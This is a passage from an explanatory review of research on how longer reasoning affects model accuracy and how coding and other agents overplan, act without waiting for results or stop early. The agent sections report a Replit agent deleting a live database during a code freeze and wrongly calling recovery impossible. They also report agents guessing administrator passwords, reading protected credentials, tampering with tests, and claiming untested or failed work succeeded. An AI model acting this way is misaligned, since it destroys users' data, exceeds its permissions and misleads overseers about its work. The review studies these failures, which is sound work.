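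Showing the models eight or sixteen example students with known grades removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. Without examples, a model can argue plausibly that sleep is important, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. With examples, it can compare each new student with similar ones.

The models also attempted 200 zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives where, who does what job, and so on. The next table compares these puzzles with the counting questions. "Down" means accuracy fell with longer reasoning.

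| Model | Counting, controlled | Counting, natural | Zebra, controlled | Zebra, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Down | Down | Up | Down |
| o3-mini | Flat | Flat | Up | Down |
| o3 | Flat | Flat | Unclear | Down |
| o4-mini | Up | Down | Unclear | Down |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Up | Down | Unclear | Down |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unclear | Down | Unclear | Down |

These labels simplify some curves. Opus 4's accuracy on the zebra puzzles rose, fell and rose again as the budget grew. One passage of the paper describes R1's controlled results on the same puzzles as a pronounced decline.

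Gema and colleagues had to design tasks that would show the effect because ordinary tests didn't. On GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems, longer reasoning changed the accuracy of the three models they tested very little. One of these sets contains irrelevant information, but it is easy to ignore, and the traces stayed below 1,000 tokens. Distracting remarks about philosophy or psychology in the counting questions lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Longer reasoning also didn't lower accuracy on most of the tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

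### What a requested budget settles

The natural condition can't separate the effect of length from the effect of confusion. Ranking five responses to the same question by length rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation, but a model may get stuck on one attempt and not on the next. The stuck attempt will tend to be both the longest and wrong. R1's fall from 70% to 30% comes from this kind of comparison, so it doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the errors.

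The controlled condition is better for testing whether longer reasoning causes errors because Gema and colleagues chose the budget. Every question appears under every budget, so an attempt is no more likely to get stuck under one budget than another unless the budget itself causes it. Some traces under the same budget will still be longer because the model got stuck, but these can't create a false trend because the researchers compared the average for each requested budget.

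In this test, the Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions when asked to think more. For o4-mini and the three open models, accuracy fell with longer reasoning only in the natural condition, and the same was true of most models on the zebra puzzles. We would expect this if confusion produced most of the long, wrong traces in those cases.

Gema and colleagues offer another explanation for the zebra results. They found that in the longest natural traces, models tried every possible arrangement and repeatedly questioned sound deductions. They suggest that an explicit budget may discourage this aimless exploration. But the same behaviour could also result from a bad start, and comparing the natural and controlled conditions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

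Even where requesting more thinking lowers accuracy, the cause may not be length alone. If the request affected accuracy only by changing the length, we could calculate the effect of one extra token:

Effect per token = (A₂ − A₁) / (L₂ − L₁)

The effect of longer reasoning can be estimated by dividing the change in average accuracy between a small and a large budget by the change in the average number of tokens the model writes. If a larger budget lengthens the average trace from 500 to 1,500 tokens and lowers accuracy from 96% to 90%, the estimated effect is a loss of six percentage points per thousand tokens. But the requested budget was only modestly correlated with actual length, and the request also changes what the model is trying to do. On a question about an apple and an orange, a model told to use thousands of tokens has little to write about except the distractions in the question.

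A third version of the experiment partly tests this by giving the model a budget but telling it that it didn't need to use all of it. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions, so the order to use every token can't be the whole explanation. On the zebra puzzles, however, o3-mini improved with larger budgets when it had to use them in full and got worse when it didn't, so the wording of the request evidently matters as well as the size of the budget.

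### Making a model continue after it has finished

A more forceful way to lengthen a trace is to prevent it from ending. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small models trained on R1's outputs. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its thinking, the researchers replaced it with "Wait", so the model had to continue. Because they imposed the added length, it couldn't have resulted from the model getting stuck.

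On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. With more thinking, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The other models and tests showed a similar rise and fall.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μπ and variance σπ², and the reward for an answer follows another with mean μr and variance σr². The expected reward is then:

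E = 1/√(2π(σr² + σπ²)) · exp(−(μr − μπ)² / (2(σr² + σπ²)))

Suppose the reward has a variance of 1 and its centre is 3 units away from the centre of the model's answers. If the model always gives the same answer, the expected reward is 0.004, because that answer is far from the best one. If the variance of its answers rises to 8, more of them land near the best one and the expected reward peaks at 0.081. At a variance of 99, most answers miss, and the expected reward falls to 0.038. If the two centres coincide, more spread always lowers the expected reward.

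On this account, the early gain in accuracy is an illusion, because the model's answers have become more varied rather than better. The evidence is a measurement of entropy, which is higher when outputs are more varied. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%.

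The entropy figures probably reflect more than which answer the model gives. If 78.3% of the answers are still right, an entropy of 3.0 would mean the wrong ones were spread over more than a thousand different answers, even if the unit is bits. Much of the increase may come from different wordings of the same answer.

The account also explains the later fall in accuracy better than the early rise. On GSM8K, the model started with more than four in five answers right, so on most questions its answers were already centred on the right one and more spread could only hurt. Randomness alone is unlikely to produce a five-point rise. The first rechecks probably corrected more answers than they spoiled.

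Spreading the tokens over several attempts worked much better than lengthening a single trace. With about 16,000 tokens per question, the smallest model lost 11.8 points on GSM8K when it used them all in one trace, but gained 10.1 points when it made independent attempts and took the most common answer.

The experiment shows that forced continuation can lower accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length because, like the penalty on switching words, it also changes what the model writes. "Wait" usually introduces a doubt, so the model repeatedly has to question an answer it was ready to give. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) adds that models forced to continue for too long start to produce repetitive output. The drop in accuracy at 16,000 tokens may therefore partly reflect this repetition rather than bad reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues also tested only models with 8 billion parameters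 or fewer.

### Holding the approach fixed

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many responses to each question from 25 models without requesting or forcing longer reasoning. They looked for pairs of responses that followed the same plan but differed in length, with one at least one and a half times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked its decisions.

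In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer responses tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. Among pairs of responses with the same plan, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared. On MATH500, the longer responses from 13 reasoning models were half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones, though the margin of error extended to no difference. For five models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, the longer responses were about two points more accurate.

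The last result helps interpret the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, who used models from the same family. These models did slightly better when they wrote more without intervention while following the same plan, but worse when they were repeatedly stopped from finishing.

Wang and Reid also examined what the extra tokens contained. Restating or elaborating a step didn't make a response more likely to be right. Where longer responses did better, they more often contained checks, such as substituting a result into the original equation.

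They conclude that the apparent penalty for length disappears once the plan is fixed. This is strong evidence that wordiness by itself does little harm, but weaker evidence about reasoning that changes course. If a model solves a problem, starts on a second approach and ends with a wrong answer, its long response no longer follows the same plan as a short, correct one. The comparison would leave out that pair, and so miss one of the main ways longer reasoning could cause an error. MATH500 is also fairly easy for many of these models, so both responses in a pair will often be right.

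### Where accuracy peaks

Accuracy also rises and then falls with response length when nobody manipulates the length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) groups questions by how often a model solves them. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and was lower for shorter and longer responses.

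The method partly determines where this peak falls. The researchers measured each length relative to the correct responses to the same question, so correct responses cluster around the middle of the scale. If wrong responses vary more in length, accuracy will peak there whatever causes the errors. The more useful result is that length matters mainly on questions a model can sometimes solve. On questions far beyond a model, a smaller or larger budget is unlikely to change much.

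Newer models can still gain a lot from far larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on hard tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, with budgets between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance kept improving well beyond the usual budgets on several tests, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones at large budgets.

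These budgets cover much more than a single chain of thought. In the main tests, the researchers limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, the length at which accuracy on the exam-style test Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The rest of the budget went on further calls, tool results and new submissions. In some runs, the model was also told whether each submission was right, and the run ended with the first correct one, so the model couldn't later replace a right answer with a wrong one. The results are therefore compatible with a limit on how much uninterrupted thinking is useful.

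*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking on factual questions sometimes reduces and sometimes increases false answers, largely because it changes how often a model attempts an answer. A model that declines more often gives fewer false answers even if it gets no more questions right.

Whether a longer chain helps can also depend on the type of question. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) compared questions that have definite answers with questions that have no settled ones, such as forecasts and dilemmas. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator for two patients. Bogdan assigned seven models to five conditions: no written reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, and no limit. He fixed the main analysis before collecting the 7,875 responses. The analysis used the assigned length because the number of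 steps a model writes may depend on how the attempt is going.

Assigning models longer reasoning lowered their accuracy on the unsettled questions by about 17 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 26. It did not lower accuracy on the control questions. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, only a tendency in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Because reasoning length was assigned at random, this is better evidence about cause than comparing traces that were naturally long or short. But the size of the drop depends on how the study scores answers to questions that have no agreed answer.

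In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted world events at five effort settings. Its accuracy improved with effort up to the second-highest setting but did not improve further at the highest. It also made many more tool calls at high effort, so some of the improvement may have come from gathering more information rather than from thinking longer about what it already had.

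## How agents plan too long, act blindly or quit too soon

A model answering an exam question gets no information beyond the prompt, but an agent can get more by acting. At each step, it can run a command and see what happens, or it can predict the result in its reasoning and continue from there. Cuadron and colleagues call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma.

Each action an agent takes uses time, its output fills some of the limited text that the model can process at once, and some actions, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo. An agent can avoid these problems by predicting an action's result instead, but the prediction can be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to rely more on their own predictions than on feedback. They also suggest that as reasoning accumulates in the prompt, it can distort how the model interprets real results.

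### What reasoning can't find out

Suppose an online shop gives a 10% discount, but a £100 order comes to £81 instead of £90. An agent can work out that the code probably applies the discount twice, because 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81. But if two parts of the program apply it, the numbers don't show which one to change. That depends on what else uses each part, and the agent has to read the code or run a test to find out.

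This limit follows from how a model produces text. Let H be everything in the prompt so far, R the reasoning that the model adds, and E a fact about the environment that the agent hasn't observed. The model generates R from H, its weights and random draws. Once we know H and the weights, R therefore tells us nothing more about E:

P(E | H, R) = P(E | H)

Reasoning is still useful, because a model may need many steps to work out what H already implies, as with the double discount. Reasoning can also help the model recall relevant facts from training, although those may be out of date. But if the prompt and the weights leave two possibilities open, more thinking can only produce a more detailed guess.

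Wrong predictions also compound. If an agent predicts each step's result correctly 90% of the time, and the predictions are independent, all five predictions in a five-step plan will be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agent that checks each result mispredicts just as often, but it can correct each error before the next step builds on it.

### One bug, four runs

The discount bug can serve as an invented illustration of a sound run and of the three patterns that Cuadron and colleagues describe. In this program, the basket page and a checkout function both take off 10%. Invoices use the checkout function but not the basket page. A sound run might go like this:

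1. The agent runs the failing test, which expects £90 and gets £81.
2. It searches the code and finds the discount in both places.
3. It removes the discount from the checkout function and runs all the tests. The basket test passes, but an invoice test now fails, with £100 instead of £90.
4. It restores that line, removes the discount from the basket page instead and reruns the tests. They all pass, and the agent ends the task.

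The agent's first guess was wrong, but one test run was enough to reveal the mistake.

In analysis paralysis, an agent keeps planning while making little progress in its environment. An error that needs a small, immediate fix often triggers it. After the test returns £81, for example, the agent writes a long plan for a new pricing module that handles several currencies and combined discounts. It creates one empty file, runs the test, gets £81 again and extends the plan to cover rounding. The agent still receives results, but responds with more planning instead of a repair. For o1, Cuadron and colleagues had to rely on what the agent visibly did, because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning traces.

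Rogue actions usually follow a setback. Suppose the agent tries to remove the discount from the checkout function, but the editing tool can't find the line. In its next turn, the agent sends four actions at once:

- the same edit with different spacing
- a second edit that adds the discount to the invoice code, which would need it if the first edit worked
- a test run
- a message that the job is done

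The first edit fails again and the second succeeds, so invoices now come to £81 too. The tests would have revealed this, but the agent has already ended the task. The loop breaks between actions because the agent chose the later ones before it had the results of the earlier ones. An observer sees several dependent actions in a single turn.

In premature disengagement, an agent ends a task because it predicts an outcome that it hasn't checked. Here, the agent removes the discount from the checkout function, calculates that 100 × 0.9 = 90 and reports that the bug is fixed. The basket is correct, but invoices show the full £100. The prediction can also be pessimistic. The agent might assume, without looking, that the second discount comes from an outside payment service it can't change, and give up. An observer sees a confident closing message and no test after the final edit.

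Cuadron and colleagues' own three examples are shorter and cruder. In each, the agent has just received an indentation error on line 10. In the first, the model discusses rewriting the whole class and then turns to another problem, while the same error keeps returning. In the second, it sends two edits in one turn. In the third, it writes that the problem is fixed and finishes without changing anything. The invented run for premature disengagement is milder because the agent made a real edit, but it also ends without a check. The patterns can overlap. The agent that sent four actions at once also disengaged prematurely, since one of the four was its closing message.

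### Batching and disobedience

An agent can reasonably send several actions in one turn if no plausible result of the first would change the others. An agent that opens the basket page, the checkout function and the invoice code together saves two rounds of waiting, and nothing in one file would have changed its decision to open the others. If the first result could change the next action, the agent should wait for it. It can also chain dependent commands with an instruction to stop at the first failure.

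Cuadron and colleagues didn't need this distinction as much, because their environment required agents to act one step at a time. Their scoring instructions therefore allow only one action per turn, so an agent that took three at once would be penalized whether they were harmless file reads or reckless edits. This makes the instructions less suitable for newer agents that can send several independent requests at once.

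The term "rogue" is also misleading here because it suggests an agent that defies its user. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. That agent broke an instruction, which can happen even when an agent waits for the result of every command. Sending ten dependent commands at once is a different problem, and an agent can do it without disobeying anyone.

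### When stopping is justified

Whether an early stop is premature or sensible depends on what the agent has found out by then. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced twelve kinds of fault into the environment of solvable repair tasks. For each lasting fault, they defined the evidence an agent needed before it could reasonably stop or change course. In one task, the agent couldn't edit the source folder because it belonged to the system administrator. The agent had enough evidence once it had been refused an edit and then checked the folder's ownership, but not after the refusal alone. For a missing software package, the agent also had to try to install it. Two other faults cleared after one or two failed attempts, so an agent that asked for help at the first error was quitting too soon.

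The eight models in this experiment were much more likely to persist too long than to quit too soon. On faults that needed outside help, they stopped without enough evidence in only about 1% of runs. They usually had enough evidence to stop after seven or eight steps, but then made 39 more tool calls on average, and a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit. These faults were chosen because the agents could not fix them, however, so the agents had more reason to stop than they would on ordinary tasks.

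*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) treats quitting as a safety measure. It tested agents in 144 scenarios in which the available actions could cause serious harm. In these scenarios, an agent may be right to quit before it tries anything, because even a trial action could do the damage. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paired tasks on which an agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back. None of the 17 models scored above 60% on the two together, and on average they were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back.

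### The 0-to-10 score

To measure the three patterns, Cuadron and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each trajectory and score it from 0 to 10. The instructions divide the scale into three bands:

| Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | It always interacts with its environment, taking one action at a time and waiting for the result. Long plans are fine if they lead to action. |
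| 4–7 | It sometimes relies too much on its reasoning. It may send several steps at once on one occasion, but never ends the task without checking. |
| 8–10 | It relies entirely on its reasoning. It plans without acting, sends several actions without waiting, or ends the task without checking. |

The instructions also include six scored examples. The three with the indentation error each get a 10. The other three each get a 0. One agent tries several variations of a configuration, another plans in detail and then tests its plan, and the third applies the same failed fix three times.

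The third agent gets a perfect score of 0 because the score measures whether an agent waits for feedback. It doesn't measure whether the agent learns from that feedback, so an agent can score 0 without making any progress.

The scoring bands and examples don't fully agree. In the examples, one turn with two edits gets a 10, but the middle band allows an agent to send several steps together once. If an agent does this once in an otherwise orderly run of fifty turns, either a 5 or a 10 is defensible. The score also doesn't show which pattern occurred, although the judge has to explain its score in writing.

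Cuadron and colleagues left the word "overthinking" out of the judge's instructions because the judge might have applied its own definition. They also withheld whether the repair had worked. Otherwise, the judge might have labelled a run premature because the repair failed, or excused the same behaviour because the repair succeeded, and this bias would have linked the scores to failure. Hiding the outcome reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a trajectory often contains the results of the agent's own tests. *ADORA* (2026), a later paper on training reasoning models, uses almost the same checklist.

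### Analysis without action in newer agents

The closest recent case of analysis paralysis comes from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which models managed a simulated lending company's finances for up to 132 months. Each month, an agent could make up to 20 enquiries and then either close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or pass.

Qwen3.5-397B made about four enquiries a month but passed 95% of the time and never closed the books. It formed an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's records, then supported the plan with repeated forecasts. It didn't try to raise money until the cash was almost gone. Only one of its five runs lasted the full 132 months.

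The model technically interacted with its environment, because it used tools to make its enquiries. But the forecasting tool worked from assumptions the model supplied, so some of the feedback was just the model's own prediction in a different form.

GPT-5.4 failed differently. It gathered information at the start, reasoned from those increasingly outdated figures for 27 months, and then did almost nothing until the money ran out. This fits Cuadron and colleagues' broader definition of overthinking, because the agent relied on old information about the company and didn't look for new information. It is not analysis paralysis, since the agent did little analysis after the beginning, and not quite premature disengagement, since the agent didn't end the task.

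*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a borderline case. A customer asked a bank's financial assistant to transfer $840,000 at once. The bank's liquidity ratio was 1.001, just above the legal minimum of 1.000, so the transfer could have caused serious trouble, but refusing it would have harmed the customer. The agent kept running validation tools without deciding, as in analysis paralysis. But it waited for every result, so it would probably score low under Cuadron and colleagues' instructions.

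### Acting on results that never came

Good recent examples of rogue actions are harder to identify. The closest is a July 2025 incident involving Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move files into the missing folder one after another and overwrote all but one. Each move probably gave a file the folder's name, replacing the previous file.

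Every move depended on a step that had failed, as in the invented run. But according to a longer account in the AI Incident Database, the loss happened because the agent didn't recognise the failure. The agent may have received the error and misread it, whereas an agent that takes rogue actions doesn't wait for the result.

Fortune (2026) describes another damaging mistake that doesn't clearly fit any of the three patterns. A setup error on a new laptop misled a coding agent about which systems were real, and it erased a live system when it was supposed to remove duplicates. Waiting for every result might not have prevented this, because the agent was wrong about what it was deleting.

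*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines 900 agent runs and finds that models often guessed how a database was organised instead of looking. Such a guess counts as a rogue action only if the agent sends further steps that depend on it before seeing the result of its first query.

### Stopping on a prediction

Premature disengagement is much easier to find. Two clear cases come from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), which compared the same system with and without written thinking. In one, the model concluded without searching that a document was inaccessible online, and returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer. In the other, it did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong, and never called the code tool that the version without thinking used correctly. The researchers chose these cases to show how thinking can hurt,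 so the examples don't indicate how often it does.

Coding agents also report that code works when they haven't run it. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its code-repair program produced the required output on both test cases, although it had never run the final version. Earlier versions may well have worked, but the claim about the final one was only a prediction.

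Agents also make pessimistic predictions. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that agents working on long security tasks sometimes achieved goals they had earlier judged impossible.

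The most extensive recent evidence about early stopping comes from *Multi-step SWE* (2026). Zeng, Liu and Lin tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 programming projects of 5 to 15 steps each. Agents had two to four hours for each step and had to build on their own earlier code. They came within five minutes of the time limit on only 12% of the steps they failed.

The researchers labelled 2,157 of the agents' final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. When an agent reported full success, the step had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were much more reliable than most, and only 26% of its claims of full success were false.

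Not all of these failures are premature disengagement in Cuadron and colleagues' sense, because many agents did run tests before they stopped. On a web-layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every test it had been given, but only two of those tests covered a layout feature that 22 of the hidden tests covered. Tests that an agent writes itself can also miss errors, because if the agent has misunderstood the requirements, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

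Similar problems occur in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37%. Their examples, which come from a separate set of claims that users had challenged, fit the pattern to different degrees:

- An agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the code discarded every instruction to create a table. The agent could have discovered this by running the code, so this is a clear case of premature disengagement.
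- An agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the next attempt. This is a partial fit, because the agent ran a real test but drew too broad a conclusion from it.
- An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. This fits none of the patterns. The agent had finished the work and simply miscounted.

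An agent may finish early without expecting to succeed. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that handle patients' cases on their behalf. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent called the "finish" command with required work still open, and only 3% of those early finishes contained no work at all. In follow-up experiments with two models, the main difficulty was finding a way to complete the case, so some agents may have stopped because they had run out of ideas. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that the same underlying failure in tool-using agents can end with the agent giving up, inventing an answer or searching until it runs out of steps, so the way a run ends is weak evidence of what went wrong.

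False claims of success are more common in some set-ups than in others. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control robots, between 88% and 98% of success claims were correct in the three set-ups with reported figures. Claude Sonnet 5, however, made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and almost all of those 70 had reached a budget limit.

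### Feedback that changes nothing

Many failures in newer agents fall outside the three patterns because the agent gets feedback but doesn't respond to it properly. Loops are the simplest case. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts a failed web-browsing agent as stuck if its last few actions were identical or if it kept repeating a short sequence. Such an agent could score 0 under Cuadron and colleagues' instructions.

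Loops can also be less obvious. *DynSTEER* (2026) monitors agents as they work and stops runs that appear to be failing. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, two-thirds of the stopped runs had stalled, typically after long periods of exploring the code and trying to repair it. As in analysis paralysis, the agents weren't making progress, but they were still taking actions throughout.

The same is true of the agents that Chen, Zhao and colleagues saw keep going after they had enough evidence to stop. In about 4% of runs with faults that needed outside help, the agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or tampered with tests. These actions are closer to what people usually mean by "rogue", but the agents could take them one at a time and read each refusal.

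In other cases, an agent finds evidence that its work is wrong but dismisses it. In one project set by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid value where the documentation required 0. It accepted the value because the older code behaved the same way, and stopped with more than three hours left.

Research agents do something similar. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight agents carry out scientific projects from the first idea to the final report. In 82.5% of 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during the final review and still reported the original conclusion. Another AI model labeled the runs, and the researchers consider this group of labels less reliable than the rest. If the figure is roughly right, making agents run more checks would not be enough, because these agents had already found the flaw.

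## What the measurements of overthinking agents show

Cuadron and colleagues used their 0-to-10 score to test whether agents that rely heavily on their own reasoning fail more often. They published the results in February 2025, so the models are old, but later papers still cite the study as evidence that agents overthink.

The researchers ran what they count as 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All of them used the same agent program, OpenHands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the trajectories. To check its scoring, four experts rated 20 randomly chosen trajectories by hand, only about one in 200, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the models tested, so it scored some of its own runs.

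### Scores and solve rates

Models with higher average overthinking scores repaired fewer issues. Each extra point on the score was associated with a solve rate about 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 lower among the others. The scores accounted for 89% of the variation in solve rates among reasoning models and 84% among the others. These linear fits can't hold across the whole scale, since a ten-point increase on the steeper one would lower the solve rate by 159 percentage points.

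Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for non-reasoning models. Cuadron and colleagues think that training in reasoning makes models more likely to simulate their environment. They suspect that doing this hurts the performance of non-reasoning models more, because those models handle long chains of reasoning badly.

Smaller models also scored higher for overthinking. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 with the R1 distillations built on it, at 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters. The distillations averaged 6.7 and the ordinary Qwen models 5.0, but the two families had similar scores at the smaller sizes. The researchers think smaller models score higher because they struggle to understand their environment and fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures.

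However, small models are also worse at programming. If weak models both write bad repairs and behave erratically, overthinking scores and solve rates will be correlated even if the erratic behaviour causes none of the failures.

Comparing models of the same size and origin removes some of this difference in ability, and the results are mixed. QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on. Only the R1 distillations scored clearly higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is also uncertain, because models trained on R1's outputs count as reasoning models but Sky-T1-32B, which was trained on QwQ's outputs, does not.

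*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correlation across models can be misleading. It tests agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. Across ten models at high effort, those that wrote more reasoning succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.70. But when each model's effort setting was raised from low to high, five improved significantly, four didn't change and one got worse. The weaker models in this group tended to write the most reasoning, which was enough to produce the correlation.

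### Numbers that don't match

Several of the statements in Cuadron and colleagues' paper disagree with its own figures:

| Statement | Figures elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|
| The study analyses 4,018 trajectories | The results section gives 3,908 |
| The study covers 19 models | The appendix lists 17 |
| Reasoning models score "nearly three times" as high as others | 3.505 against 2.228, or about 1.6 times |
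| o1 scores 35% higher at low effort than at high effort | 2.774 against 2.426, or about 14% |

The model counts may differ for a harmless reason, such as counting o1 separately at each setting. But 19 models attempting all 500 tasks once would produce 9,500 trajectories, so many of the average scores must be based on only some of the tasks.

The o1 comparison is the most informative of these results because it varies the amount of thinking within a single model. At high effort, o1 used more reasoning tokens than at lower effort, but it repaired more issues (29.1% against 21.0%) and its overthinking score was 0.35 points lower. That gap is small, since individual runs typically fell about three points above or below the average. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that these agents failed because they wrote too many tokens.

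### Keeping the run with the lower score

Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between attempts. They ran o1 several times at low effort on each task and kept the run with the lowest score.

| Method | Issues repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One low-effort run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two low-effort runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three low-effort runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
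| One high-effort run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The paper's abstract summarises this as an improvement of almost 30% and a 43% reduction in costs, but the two figures have different baselines. Two low-effort runs repaired 30% more issues than one, at twice the cost. They cost 43% less than a high-effort run but repaired slightly fewer issues. With three runs, the method still cost less than the high-effort run and repaired more issues, though only by 1.2 percentage points, or about six tasks out of 500. The costs also exclude using Claude to read and score every trajectory.

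The experiment is nevertheless better evidence for the score than the comparison across models is, because both runs come from the same model on the same task. The choice between runs matters only when exactly one succeeds. If the runs were independent, that would happen on 2 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 33%, of tasks, and a random pick would be right half the time. To gain 6.3 percentage points over a random pick, selecting by score had to yield the successful run in about 69% of those cases. If the two runs tended to succeed on the same tasks, there were fewer such cases, and that percentage must have been higher.

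So the score contains information about which run worked, but this doesn't show that overthinking caused the other run to fail. An agent might plan at length or give up because its repair isn't working, and Claude could often see the failing tests in the trajectory. The experiment also doesn't compare the score with a simpler rule, such as keeping the run whose own tests passed.

### The effect of the interface

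Adding function calling to the interface produced the largest improvement in the study. It raised high-effort o1's solve rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its average score from 2.43 to 1.05. With function calling, a model requests a tool in a fixed format that has separate fields for the tool's name and inputs. Without it, the model writes its action as text, following examples in the prompt, and the program has to extract the action.

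Cuadron and colleagues see function calling as a promising way to reduce overthinking. But function calling could have changed both numbers without changing how o1 balances reasoning and action. A model that writes actions as free text can easily add a second edit or a closing message to the same reply, and the scoring instructions count either as a serious fault. It can also lose turns to formatting mistakes. Function calling makes these problems less likely because it fixes the format of each action.

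With function calling, o1's solve rate also rose more than the drop in its overthinking score would predict. In the trend for reasoning models, a 1.38-point drop goes with a solve rate about 11 percentage points higher, but o1 gained 18.6. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, function calling raised o1's result only from 36% to 41%. The researchers conclude that function calling alone can't explain the whole gain on SWE-bench Verified.

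The interface for submitting actions may also account for some of the gap between 2.2 and 3.5 in the main comparison. Three of the nine non-reasoning models in the appendix support function calling, but only one of the eight reasoning models does.

Newer results confirm that the program around a model strongly affects how many tokens it uses. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, in different agent programs on the same tasks at the same effort setting. It wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one program as in another. Three of the programs started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries. In another case, the program offered a time limit and then rejected it, which made the model repeat calls. Someone who saw only the token counts might have attributed the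 extra tokens to the model.

### SWE-bench Verified has worn out

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a test since Cuadron and colleagues used it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports that Epoch's February 2026 upgrade to its agent program, environments and token limits raised scores significantly. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working fixes. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

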